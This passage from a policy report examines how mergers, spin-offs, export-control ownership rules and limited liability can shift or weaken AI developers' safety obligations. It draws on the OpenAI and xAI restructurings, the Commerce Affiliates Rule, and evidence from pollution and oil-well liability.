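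The Conversation found that OpenAI had also changed the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, which no longer said that AI should "safely" benefit humanity. The memorandum ties directors' duty to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the new wording did not by itself change that duty.

Musk also sued over the restructuring, but a California jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was good for the charity.

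### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, according to Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI*. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. In May Musk announced that SpaceX would absorb xAI and sell its AI products under the name SpaceXAI, as Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reported.

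Wikipedia describes SpaceXAI as a division, which is part of a company and not a separate legal entity. The duties under California's SB 53 fall on the developer, which is now SpaceX if it has legally absorbed xAI, or xAI if that company still exists as a subsidiary and trains models under the new brand. Musk's announcement suggests that SpaceX has absorbed xAI, but only the legal filings could confirm this.

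It is also unclear from news of the merger which entity now publishes xAI's framework, or whether the framework has changed. The August 2025 version made an unusually clear promise by setting a limit on the MASK honesty test. If SpaceX adopted that version unchanged, SB 53 would require SpaceX to follow it. But if SpaceX published a framework without the limit, it could argue that this was a new company's first framework, so it had no change to justify.

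SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so the effect of a purchase depends on who controlled the companies beforehand. Suppose a rocket company with $4 billion in revenue bought a laboratory with $300 million. The purchase would bring the laboratory over the threshold if different people had controlled the two companies, but it would change nothing if the same person had controlled both, because they would already have been affiliates. If Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before February 2026, California would already have counted their revenue together, along with that of X.

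### Merger, asset sale and spin-off

A safety promise in a company's charter governs only that company, and a contract binds only the parties that signed it. A published policy usually isn't binding unless a statute requires the company to follow it. These promises survive a restructuring only if something binds the company that takes over the work to keep them.

Suppose that Alder, which promises 8 weeks of testing, wants to transfer its laboratory to Elm, the new company from the earlier example.

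| Transaction | Who is liable for Alder's past breaches | Who decides how long to test the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Elm absorbs Alder in a merger | Elm | Elm |
| Elm buys Alder's shares | Alder | Alder, under its new owner |
| Elm buys Alder's models and computers | Usually Alder | Elm |
| Alder spins off its laboratory | Usually Alder, though the companies can agree to share the cost | The new company |

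In a merger, the surviving company automatically takes on the other's contracts and debts. If Alder merged into Elm, Elm would normally have to honour a contract in which Alder had promised a customer 8 weeks of testing. But Alder's charter would no longer apply, and Elm could publish its own framework promising 2 weeks. Delaware courts have held that a shareholder's right to veto charter amendments may not cover a merger unless the charter says so. OpenAI's lawyers dealt with this by requiring the Foundation's approval for changes that single out its special shares for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

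If Elm bought Alder's shares instead, Alder would remain the developer, with the same charter, contracts and framework. This appears to be how SpaceX first took over xAI, since it-daily's *Following the merger* describes a stock swap. The duties continue after a share purchase, but the new owner can appoint directors who will rewrite the policy.

In an asset sale, the buyer generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. Elm could buy the models, rent the computers and hire the staff without taking on Alder's promise to test models for 8 weeks. US courts make exceptions if the sale amounts to a merger, if the buyer is a continuation of the seller, or if the parties meant to defraud creditors. Judges developed these exceptions for debts and injuries, and might not use them to hold Elm to the testing promise for future models.

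The OpenAI Foundation must approve any sale of a material part of the company's assets. But asset sales are not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice to California. The Foundation could therefore approve a sale without warning Bonta, unless the sale also changed control of the company or triggered another item on the list.

In a spin-off, a company puts part of its business into a new company and gives the shares to its own shareholders. If OpenAI Group did this with a laboratory and divided the shares according to shareholders' stakes in October 2025, the Foundation would own 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft 27 percent. The Foundation would not control it unless the new company also issued special shares. The safety committee oversees only affiliates that OpenAI controls, so it would lose its authority over the laboratory.

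The Foundation could prevent this by replacing the OpenAI directors who proposed the spin-off. Its right to approve asset sales might not help, because a spin-off gives shares away instead of selling assets. To keep the committee's powers, the Foundation would have to insist that the new company sign the same safety contract before the separation.

### Influence that merger review misses

Competition authorities may miss a change in who has power over a developer, because their merger reviews usually depend on whether one company has gained control of another. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI laboratories and large technology companies since late 2023, and placed nearly all of them outside merger law.

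The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, had informal access to OpenAI's governance, was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA still concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had found other investors and could now build more computing capacity elsewhere, although Microsoft kept a right to match other suppliers' offers.

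Microsoft gave up that right in the restructuring of October 2025 but kept other ties to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Obsolete lists Microsoft among the parties that could have blocked the restructuring. A company can therefore influence a developer's most important decisions without legally controlling it.

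An affiliate rule based on control, such as the FRONTIER Act's, has the same weakness. A supplier of computing power could press a laboratory to release a model sooner, or refuse to run a model the supplier considered unsafe, without any change in the laboratory's ownership.

Direct competitors also sign compute contracts with each other. When Musk announced the end of xAI as a separate company, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic, whose models compete with SpaceX's own, access to Colossus 1, a supercomputer built by xAI. Vaithyanathan warns that such arrangements can show a supplier how a rival uses its computers and what the rival plans to build.

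Authorities can sometimes judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. Brazil ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection because it resembled an ordinary acquisition. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships for a broader study. Vaithyanathan acknowledges that a test broad enough to cover every source of influence would also cover ordinary investments. Merger review is also mainly about competition, so an authority might block a deal or attach conditions to it without ever considering how long the laboratory tests its models.

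## Export controls: subsidiaries of restricted companies and ownership rules

Export controls, like merger review, require deciding when the law should treat two companies as one. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies it considers a danger to its security. A listed company can form a subsidiary with a separate name and registration, and a rule that applies only to the listed names won't cover it. The Commerce Department issued a rule in September 2025 to cover such subsidiaries, but suspended it six weeks later under a trade deal with China.

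### The Entity List and the 1260H list

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that it believes threaten US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules may need a licence. For some listed companies, the requirement covers every such item and officials refuse applications by default, while for others it covers fewer items and officials decide case by case. A committee of several government departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

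Until 2025, these restrictions applied to a related company only if it was not "legally distinct" from the listed one. A branch in the same country was covered even under another name, because it is part of the company. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so it was free to buy unless Commerce listed it too. Commerce explained in a Federal Register notice (2025) that listed companies could create new companies abroad to get round the restrictions, and that officials had to keep publishing new rules to add these companies to the list.

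The Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies the Pentagon accuses of links to the Chinese military, has much less effect on trade. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the list restricts what the Defense Department may buy, and companies doing business with the US government must also comply with it. The list does not bar American companies from selling to the companies it names.

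### AI services for Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all three of which are on the 1260H list. Both suppliers confirmed it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* explains that the sales were legal. US law restricted access to a few of the most advanced models, but had no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies, even those on the 1260H list.

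The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* describes the subsidiaries as able to sign contracts that their parents in China could not. The suppliers' own policies probably stopped the parents more than US law did. OpenAI blocks direct access to its models from mainland China, and a Singapore address got the three groups past that restriction.

A subsidiary in Singapore is not in itself a sign of evasion. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each opened an AI laboratory there in the past year, and that Tencent had increased its investment in the country. A supplier can't tell from the address whether the customer is running a local business or passing the service to its parent.

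The three leading American suppliers deal with this uncertainty differently.

| Supplier | Policy on Chinese-owned customers outside mainland China | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serves some of them, in countries where it can enforce safeguards | Monitoring for misuse |
| Google | Offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong | Terms that forbid distilling its models into rival ones |
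| Anthropic | Refuses companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate | Checks on who owns the customer |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it doesn't think "nationality alone should decide access". Anthropic adopted the opposite policy in September 2025. It refuses any company controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such businesses to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what the people who run them want. The Daily Tribune (2025) quoted one commentator who called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

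Anthropic's policy doesn't depend on a government list, so a company can't get around it by forming a subsidiary that officials haven't noticed yet. But it also excludes Chinese-owned businesses that nobody suspects of anything, which OpenAI's policy avoids doing.

### What the suppliers did about misuse

OpenAI had already suspended access for developers linked to Alibaba in June after detecting suspected distillation, and had reported the matter to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it. About a week before the report, Anthropic announced measures to close loopholes in its own ban. Later in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. Alibaba asked a US court to remove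 it from the 1260H list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious".

Anthropic's experience suggests that an ownership policy cannot stop a determined customer. In June it told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with its model Claude. That would average about 1,150 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a developer. Alibaba did not comment on the allegation. A customer who opens an account under a false name doesn't need a subsidiary, because a supplier can't apply an ownership rule without knowing who the customer is.

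### How the Affiliates Rule adds up stakes

Commerce's Affiliates Rule extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. It also applies to companies on a separate list of military buyers and to some companies under Treasury sanctions.

In the notice's example, companies A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent, so listed companies own 50 percent of C and the rule covers it. C owns 50 percent of D. Because C is covered, its whole stake in D counts and the rule covers D as well, even though multiplying the stakes along the chain would give A and B only 25 percent of D.

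A's restrictions are stricter than B's. A needs a licence for every item covered by the export rules, and officials refuse by default, while B needs one for fewer items and officials decide case by case. C and D are subject to A's restrictions, and still would be if A owned 15 percent of C and B owned 35 percent.

The following table shows what small changes to this chain would do, assuming that an unlisted buyer takes any shares sold.

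| Change | Restricted companies' stake in C | Restricted companies' stake in D | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 50 percent | C and D |
| B sells 1 percent of C | 49 percent | 0 | Neither |
| C sells 1 percent of D | 50 percent | 49 percent | C only |
| C sells 1 percent of D to A | 50 percent | 50 percent | C and D |

In the second row, two companies stop being restricted when B sells one percentage point. D's figure falls to zero because C no longer counts as a restricted owner.

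The Treasury has long used the same calculation for its sanctions list, and Commerce copied it so that sellers would not have to learn a second test. Treasury's sanctions are harsher, because Americans may not deal with a sanctioned company without permission and must freeze any of its property that they hold.

| Rule | Whose stakes count | Threshold | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | People and companies under full sanctions | 50 percent or more | Americans may not deal with it and must freeze its property |
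| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Companies on the Entity List and certain other lists | 50 percent or more | Sellers need the same licences as for its strictest listed owner |
| Anthropic's terms | Companies with headquarters in countries it does not serve | More than 50 percent, or control | Anthropic refuses to serve it |

Even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force, it might not have stopped the sales in Singapore. It doesn't apply to the 1260H list, so the three parents' place on that list would not have restricted their subsidiaries. The rule also extends to subsidiaries only the licence requirements that their parents already have, so if an American supplier needs no licence to sell an AI service to the parent, it needs none to sell it to the subsidiary. To prevent such sales, Congress or Commerce would have to restrict the service itself as well as decide which companies count as Chinese.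 Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the most advanced models kept from companies based in China, wherever they log in.

### Suspended in exchange for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. China had restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend those restrictions and the United States agreed to suspend the rule, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The rule's one-year suspension began on 10 November.

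Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was to return automatically a year later. In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce by two months, and on 9 November Commerce postponed the rule's return to match. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the new end date for the suspension and stresses that the text of the rule has not changed. The rule will then take effect again unless Commerce acts again.

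Nobody can say how well the rule works, because it was in force for only six weeks and a temporary licence still allowed some sales to the newly covered companies during that time. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that the rule's future will depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. The government had called the rule necessary for national security, but China wanted it removed and was willing to make concessions in return.

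### Staying below 50 percent

A listed company can lawfully get round the rule by selling shares, as B does in the table. It may lose little by doing so, because the rule counts ownership and ignores control. If A and B kept 49 percent of C and the right to appoint most of its directors, they could still run it. Commerce treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that requires suppliers to look more closely, and it can add C to the Entity List by name. But officials would then be listing companies one at a time, which the rule was meant to avoid. Commerce asked for comments on lowering the threshold below 50 percent, but any other threshold would have the same weakness.

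A test of control, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would cover C but is harder for a seller to apply. China's government has gone further than a test of control. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company, because it considered the legal paperwork less important than whether the deal would transfer a strategic capability. A test of what a deal would transfer is hard to evade, but its results are also hard to predict. Meta had already completed the purchase when China's commerce ministry announced its investigation.

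Owners can also hide a stake through a nominee, a person or company that holds shares in its own name for someone else. If a nominee held B's 15 percent of C, a seller might see only A's 35 percent and conclude that it needed no licence. Hiding the stake, unlike selling it, doesn't change who owns C, so a sale to C without a licence would still be a breach. The seller could be liable even if it was deceived, because the rule imposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

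Companies can also avoid the rule without selling shares or using a nominee. The rule covers companies that a listed company owns, but not the listed company's parent or other companies the parent owns. An unlisted parent can therefore form a new company to do the buying. The rule also excludes companies registered in the United States, even those wholly owned by a listed company, although they need a licence to export controlled items.

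### What the checks cost sellers

Before the Affiliates Rule, a seller could check a customer's name against a government database. Under the rule, that database no longer includes every restricted company, so the seller has to find out who owns the customer. If the seller knows that a listed company owns part of the customer but can't establish how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls these duties "eye-popping".

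Commerce estimated that the suspension would save 245 licence applications in a year. At its figure of 29.7 minutes per application, that is about 121 hours of paperwork nationwide. Most of the burden comes from checking customers who turn out not to need a licence. A seller that spent two hours on each of 2,000 foreign business customers would spend 4,000 hours on checks, not counting any applications. Commerce replies that sellers should already be making such checks for the Treasury's rule, and that commercial databases can help. This is a fair answer for a bank or a large manufacturer, but a small exporter may find it cheaper to stop selling to customers whose ownership is unclear, including many that are harmless.

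A restriction can also be so broad that a seller cannot easily separate the customers it covers from the rest. In June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its Mythos and Fable models. Under the government's reading of export rules, Anthropic couldn't offer the models to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on 1 July after Commerce lifted the restrictions.

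### Tracking owners and key people

The Atlantic Council proposes requiring businesses that resell AI services, and the companies that buy them, to disclose their beneficial owners all the way down the chain. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or profits from a company, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. Officials would also keep track of the directors, controlling owners and other key people of restricted companies, so that they could recognize a new company with the same people. The proposal would also extend US screening of foreign investments to offensive AI capabilities and seek similar rules from allied governments.

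The evidence comes from the spyware industry, which sells software for secretly breaking into phones and computers. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. Some countries never joined and others enforced it loosely, so vendors could relocate when a government became stricter. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project mapped the market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. The project also found that founders and staff often reappeared at new companies after their old ones attracted attention or stopped making money.

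This is good evidence that rules tied to a company's name or country fall behind companies that can move. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because it doesn't show that tracking owners and staff would have stopped the spyware vendors. The vendors were also trying to reach more customers, while the Chinese groups in Singapore were buyers. Employment history can mislead too, since an engineer who left a restricted company years ago may have no connection with it now. American trucking law already treats shared managers as evidence of a link between companies, though with little enforcement so far. Shared staff would be a better reason to investigate a customer than to refuse it automatically.

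Tracking people should be easier for a safety regulator, which has only a few frontier developers to watch, than for an AI supplier with a large and changing set of customers.

### Ownership rules for AI developers

A 50 percent rule could fill the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves for joint ventures, because it would add the owners' stakes together. Commerce's practice of applying the strictest owner's restrictions could also determine which standard the laboratory must follow. If Alder, which tests its models for 8 weeks, owned 35 percent and Cedar, which tests for 2, owned 15 percent, the laboratory would have to test for 8 weeks. But this would add to the penalty on strict developers, because Cedar could cut the laboratory's required testing to 5 weeks by choosing Birch as its partner instead.

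The rule would not cover a spin-off. Alder would own none of the new company, so the new company would not inherit Alder's duty.

Export controls are also a limited guide to enforcement, because they restrict who may buy, while a safety standard governs how a developer works. An American supplier can obey an export ban by refusing a sale, without the foreign buyer's cooperation. A duty to test each new model for 8 weeks depends on the cooperation of the developer itself. Share registers could help a regulator establish that the joint laboratory owed 8 weeks of testing, but the regulator would have to examine the laboratory's records to find out whether the tests took place.

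## Polluting industries: companies set up to limit liability

If the joint laboratory skipped its tests and its model caused a disaster, a court could order the laboratory to pay damages, but the victims could collect no more than it owned. The owners of a corporation normally lose only what they put into it. This rule, called limited liability, protects parent companies as well as small shareholders. Much of the evidence on how companies use it comes from the chemical and oil industries, where an accident or an old waste site can cost more than the responsible company is worth.

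### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent, preventing an average of $10 million of harm a year (1 percent of $1 billion), ten times its cost. But the subsidiary can lose at most $10 million, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $100,000 a year. The subsidiary makes more money without the safeguard, and a fine or damages award above $10 million would not change that.

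Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, by van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), explains that a company that can use bankruptcy to escape liability after a major accident is unlikely to choose the right level of care or scale of operation.

| What the company can lose | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $1 million a year to the company? |
|---|---|---|
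| $10 million | $0.1 million | No |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | Yes |

The safeguard is worth buying only if the company has more than $100 million to lose. A parent with $5 billion would therefore buy it when doing the dangerous work itself, but not when giving the work to a subsidiary with $10 million. This explains why a parent might set up such a subsidiary, but not how often parents do. Protected companies may be careless even if nobody created them to escape liability.

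### Moving dangerous work to smaller companies

The classic study of restructuring is Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, which deals with harms such as occupational disease that may appear many years after a worker's exposure. Because the damages are large and the harm is delayed, a company has both a reason to avoid paying and time to find a way. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that companies would hand the dangerous steps of production to small separate firms. In a regression on US data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

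This is only indirect evidence that companies restructure to escape liability, because a count of new firms doesn't show who founded them or why. Some may have been spin-offs and others ordinary start-ups. OSHA also began work in 1971, so new safety rules may explain part of the change.

Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found a similar pattern in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. Companies that faced claims over workers' exposure to hazardous materials were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house, and small firms' production in those industries rose. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent. By contrast, *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) describes companies that responded to a new liability risk by growing, which leaves more assets exposed to a claim.

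Researchers can study oil and gas wells more closely, because they can follow each well from one company to the next. When a well stops producing, its last operator must plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Plugging earns the operator no income, so a company about to go bankrupt has little reason to do it.

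*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left changed hands more often, and usually went to a smaller company. Five years after a transfer, companies were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged a non-producing well than if it had stayed with the same operator.

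Large companies may be selling these wells to avoid the cost of plugging them, or small companies may be able to run old wells more cheaply. NBER reports some evidence for the second explanation, since wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing. A non-producing well that passed from a large firm to a small one was about 9 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that a large firm kept. The gap was wider, about 13 points, for wells that passed from one small firm to another, where no wealthy seller was avoiding plugging costs. The transfers leave more wells unplugged, but the sellers' motives are harder to establish.

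ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that acquired several hundred old wells starting in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Leaving wells to the government through bankruptcy is common enough that researchers and activists call it "the playbook".

### Subsidiaries after *United States v. Bestfoods*

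A 1980 US law known as Superfund lets the EPA make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. The average cleanup costs $43 million. Courts disagreed about when the parent of a subsidiary that could not pay counted as an operator. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it itself helped run the polluting facility. Choosing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policies are normal oversight and do not make the parent liable. A court can still hold the parent liable as an owner if the corporate form has been abused.

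The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the parts of the country where courts had used the broader tests. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in those areas, about half of its sample, with plants in places where parents already had that protection. The comparison covers 1994 to 2003 and allows for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. It looks mainly at waste released into the ground, which Superfund cleanups usually deal with.

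In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They did not measurably increase production or employment, so higher output doesn't explain the rise. They cut back by 15 to 17 percent on pollution controls that involved changing equipment or production processes, but their use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem.

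This is strong evidence that protected companies take less care. The study measured pollution at subsidiaries' plants but not whether parents created new subsidiaries to hold them, so it is not evidence that companies restructure. The plants also reported their own emissions. The EPA may have pursued weak subsidiaries less after the ruling because it expected to recover less money, which could explain part of the increase.

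Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer in a chemical company's corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. Companies may add layers to shield themselves from penalties, but groups with many layers may also do more polluting work for other reasons.

### Texas oil producers and the bond requirement

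In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security, which the state could use if a company failed to clean up after itself. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price of a bond based on the company's finances and safety record. Careless companies therefore paid more, even those with too little money to worry about a lawsuit.

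In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to measure the effect of bankruptcy protection. The online appendix gives the share of established producers that left the industry each year, with years starting in March.

| Size of producer | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as it took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 percent | 28.3 percent | 8.4 percent |
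| Second fifth | 9.9 percent | 22.1 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 percent | 13.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 percent | 9.2 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 4.3 percent |

The smallest producers had revenue below about $27,000 a year. Many of them left within a year, while the largest producers hardly reacted. Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of producers. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

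Safety improved too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month in total, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. Boomhower estimated a smaller fall in blowouts, 51 percent, when using Louisiana, which did not change its rule, as a comparison, though the Louisiana data are less detailed.

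The results show that producers with little to lose had been taking too little care, but they are less informative about whether companies restructured to limit liability. Texas records showed that 1,175 of 10,489 operators shared owners with at least one other operator, and the results barely changed when Boomhower treated each set of related operators as one firm. Most small producers therefore seem to have been ordinary small businesses rather than shells for larger ones, although the records may have missed some links.

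### Making parents pay

In the opening example, holding the parent liable would put the whole $1 billion at stake, and the parent would buy the safeguard. But it might also give up useful ventures because it could no longer limit its losses. A narrow rule like the one in *Bestfoods* can discourage supervision, because a parent that sends its own engineers to run a dangerous plant risks liability that it could avoid by only approving the budget. Making parents liable for every subsidiary they control would remove that reason to stay away from safety work, but they could still sell the dangerous operation to an unrelated company or buy the product from one.

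Even a large parent company may be unable to pay. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and Akey and Appel note that the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

Another option is to keep limited liability but let courts disregard it when someone has abused it. This spares honest companies, but courts act only after the harm, and often after a long lawsuit. Managers deciding whether to buy a safeguard therefore have to guess what a court will do years later. In the example, they would buy it if they believed there was a fairly small chance, above about 9 percent, that a court would make the parent pay the full $1 billion. At 9.1 percent, the group's average loss from an accident is about $100 million (0.091 × $1 billion + 0.909 × $10 million), the point at which the safeguard pays for itself.

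### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance works before any harm occurs. If the subsidiary had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The subsidiary would spend $1 million on the safeguard to save $10 million in premiums. But if it earned only $6 million a year before paying for insurance, it would have to close. Closing would be the right outcome, because even with the safeguard its work causes $10 million of harm in an average year.

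Even careful small companies may leave if insurers can't tell them from careless ones, and so charge both too much or refuse to cover them at all. Insurance Journal's *Well-Control Coverage Drying Up for Small, Independents in Oil Patch* (2001) reported such a shortage of coverage just as Texas was preparing its bond rule. In the Texas study, the companies with the worst records left, which suggests that insurers, who had years of violations and abandoned wells to go by, could tell the difference reasonably well.

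Bonds also fail if they are too small. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* puts the bond for a single Texas well at $2 per foot of depth, and the state's estimate of the average plugging cost in 2024 at about $16 per foot. The owner of a 5,000-foot well would therefore save about $70,000 by abandoning it and forfeiting a $10,000 bond instead of paying about $80,000 to plug it. More than 20 years after the rule took effect, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Some operators also put off the plugging cost by having a well produce just enough to count as active.

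Armitage said in Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?* that states should require adequate financial security from the start of a well's life. A new well can earn enough to pay for its own bond, but a nearly empty one may not. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to require insurance before training or release, while investors still want to put money in.

### Duties on named officers

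A law can also make particular managers answer for safety. An officer with $20 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster either, so personal fines have the same weakness. Prison or a ban from the industry is different, because a subsidiary can't take the punishment for its manager. The FRONTIER Act would use this threat against people who wilfully defy an emergency order.

None of the three main studies tested such duties, but Akey and Appel's results suggest that managers' own interests matter, because the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives stood to earn more if the share price became more volatile. But personal liability may lead good managers to refuse the job, demand higher pay, or spend their time building a record that protects them. A company can also give the title to someone with no real power to delay a release, so the law would need to name a sufficiently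 senior position.

### What SB 1047 told the courts to do

California's vetoed SB 1047 combined several of these designs. Each year, a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement that the company complied with the law and describe how they had checked. The bill set no separate penalty for the officer.

It also dealt directly with companies that hide behind subsidiaries. Under the final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a court had to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met:

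- in setting up their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"
- as a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order

Joint liability would have let the state collect the whole amount from whichever affiliate had the money. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that tests its models for 8 weeks, gave a dangerous model to a subsidiary, which then caused $1 billion in harm.

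| Why Alder set up the subsidiary | What the subsidiary can pay | Would the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| To keep claims away from the parent | $10 million | Probably |
| To keep claims away from the parent | $1 billion, through insurance | No, because the state can recover the money |
| To bring in outside investors | $10 million | Probably not, because avoiding liability was not the purpose |

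The third row shows the clause's main weakness. Restructurings usually have several purposes, and the changes at OpenAI and xAI had business reasons that any company could cite. The state would have needed internal messages or testimony to prove that Alder meant to avoid liability, and would then have had to show that its steps were unreasonable. A rule that made parent companies automatically liable would not require proof of motive, but it would also apply to subsidiaries set up in good faith.

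Another clause in SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to others in exchange for access to its products, so Alder could not have made its customers agree to pay its penalties. But neither this clause nor the one on affiliates covered a sale to an unrelated company. The affiliates clause also dealt with enforcement, and would not have bound the subsidiary to Alder's 8-week promise.

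SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, has no similar clause. This makes little difference to its fines, since a subsidiary with $10 million could pay the $1 million maximum ten times. The omission matters more in lawsuits over actual harm, where damages can be far larger than any fine. Only comparing successive drafts of New York's RAISE Act could show whether it ever had such a clause.

### Developers with large assets

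When Texas required oil producers to post bonds, small companies reacted most strongly and the largest hardly reacted. Frontier developers are more like the largest producers, since a developer with $20 billion in assets already has good reason to avoid causing $1 billion in harm. Akey and Appel likewise found the strongest effects where the subsidiary was weak, or where the parent was in financial trouble or already had environmental liabilities. For moderate harms, the evidence is therefore a reason to watch the legal entity that holds the risk more than the group's wealth.

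That entity could have few assets even in an expensive industry. A subsidiary might spend $500 million on rented computers and still own almost nothing, if its parent paid the bills each month and licensed the model to it. A developer could also hire a thinly funded contractor to run its most dangerous tests. Harm from a cyberattack may appear within days, which leaves less time to move assets away than an occupational disease does, but a developer wouldn't need that time if it made one of these arrangements before the test.

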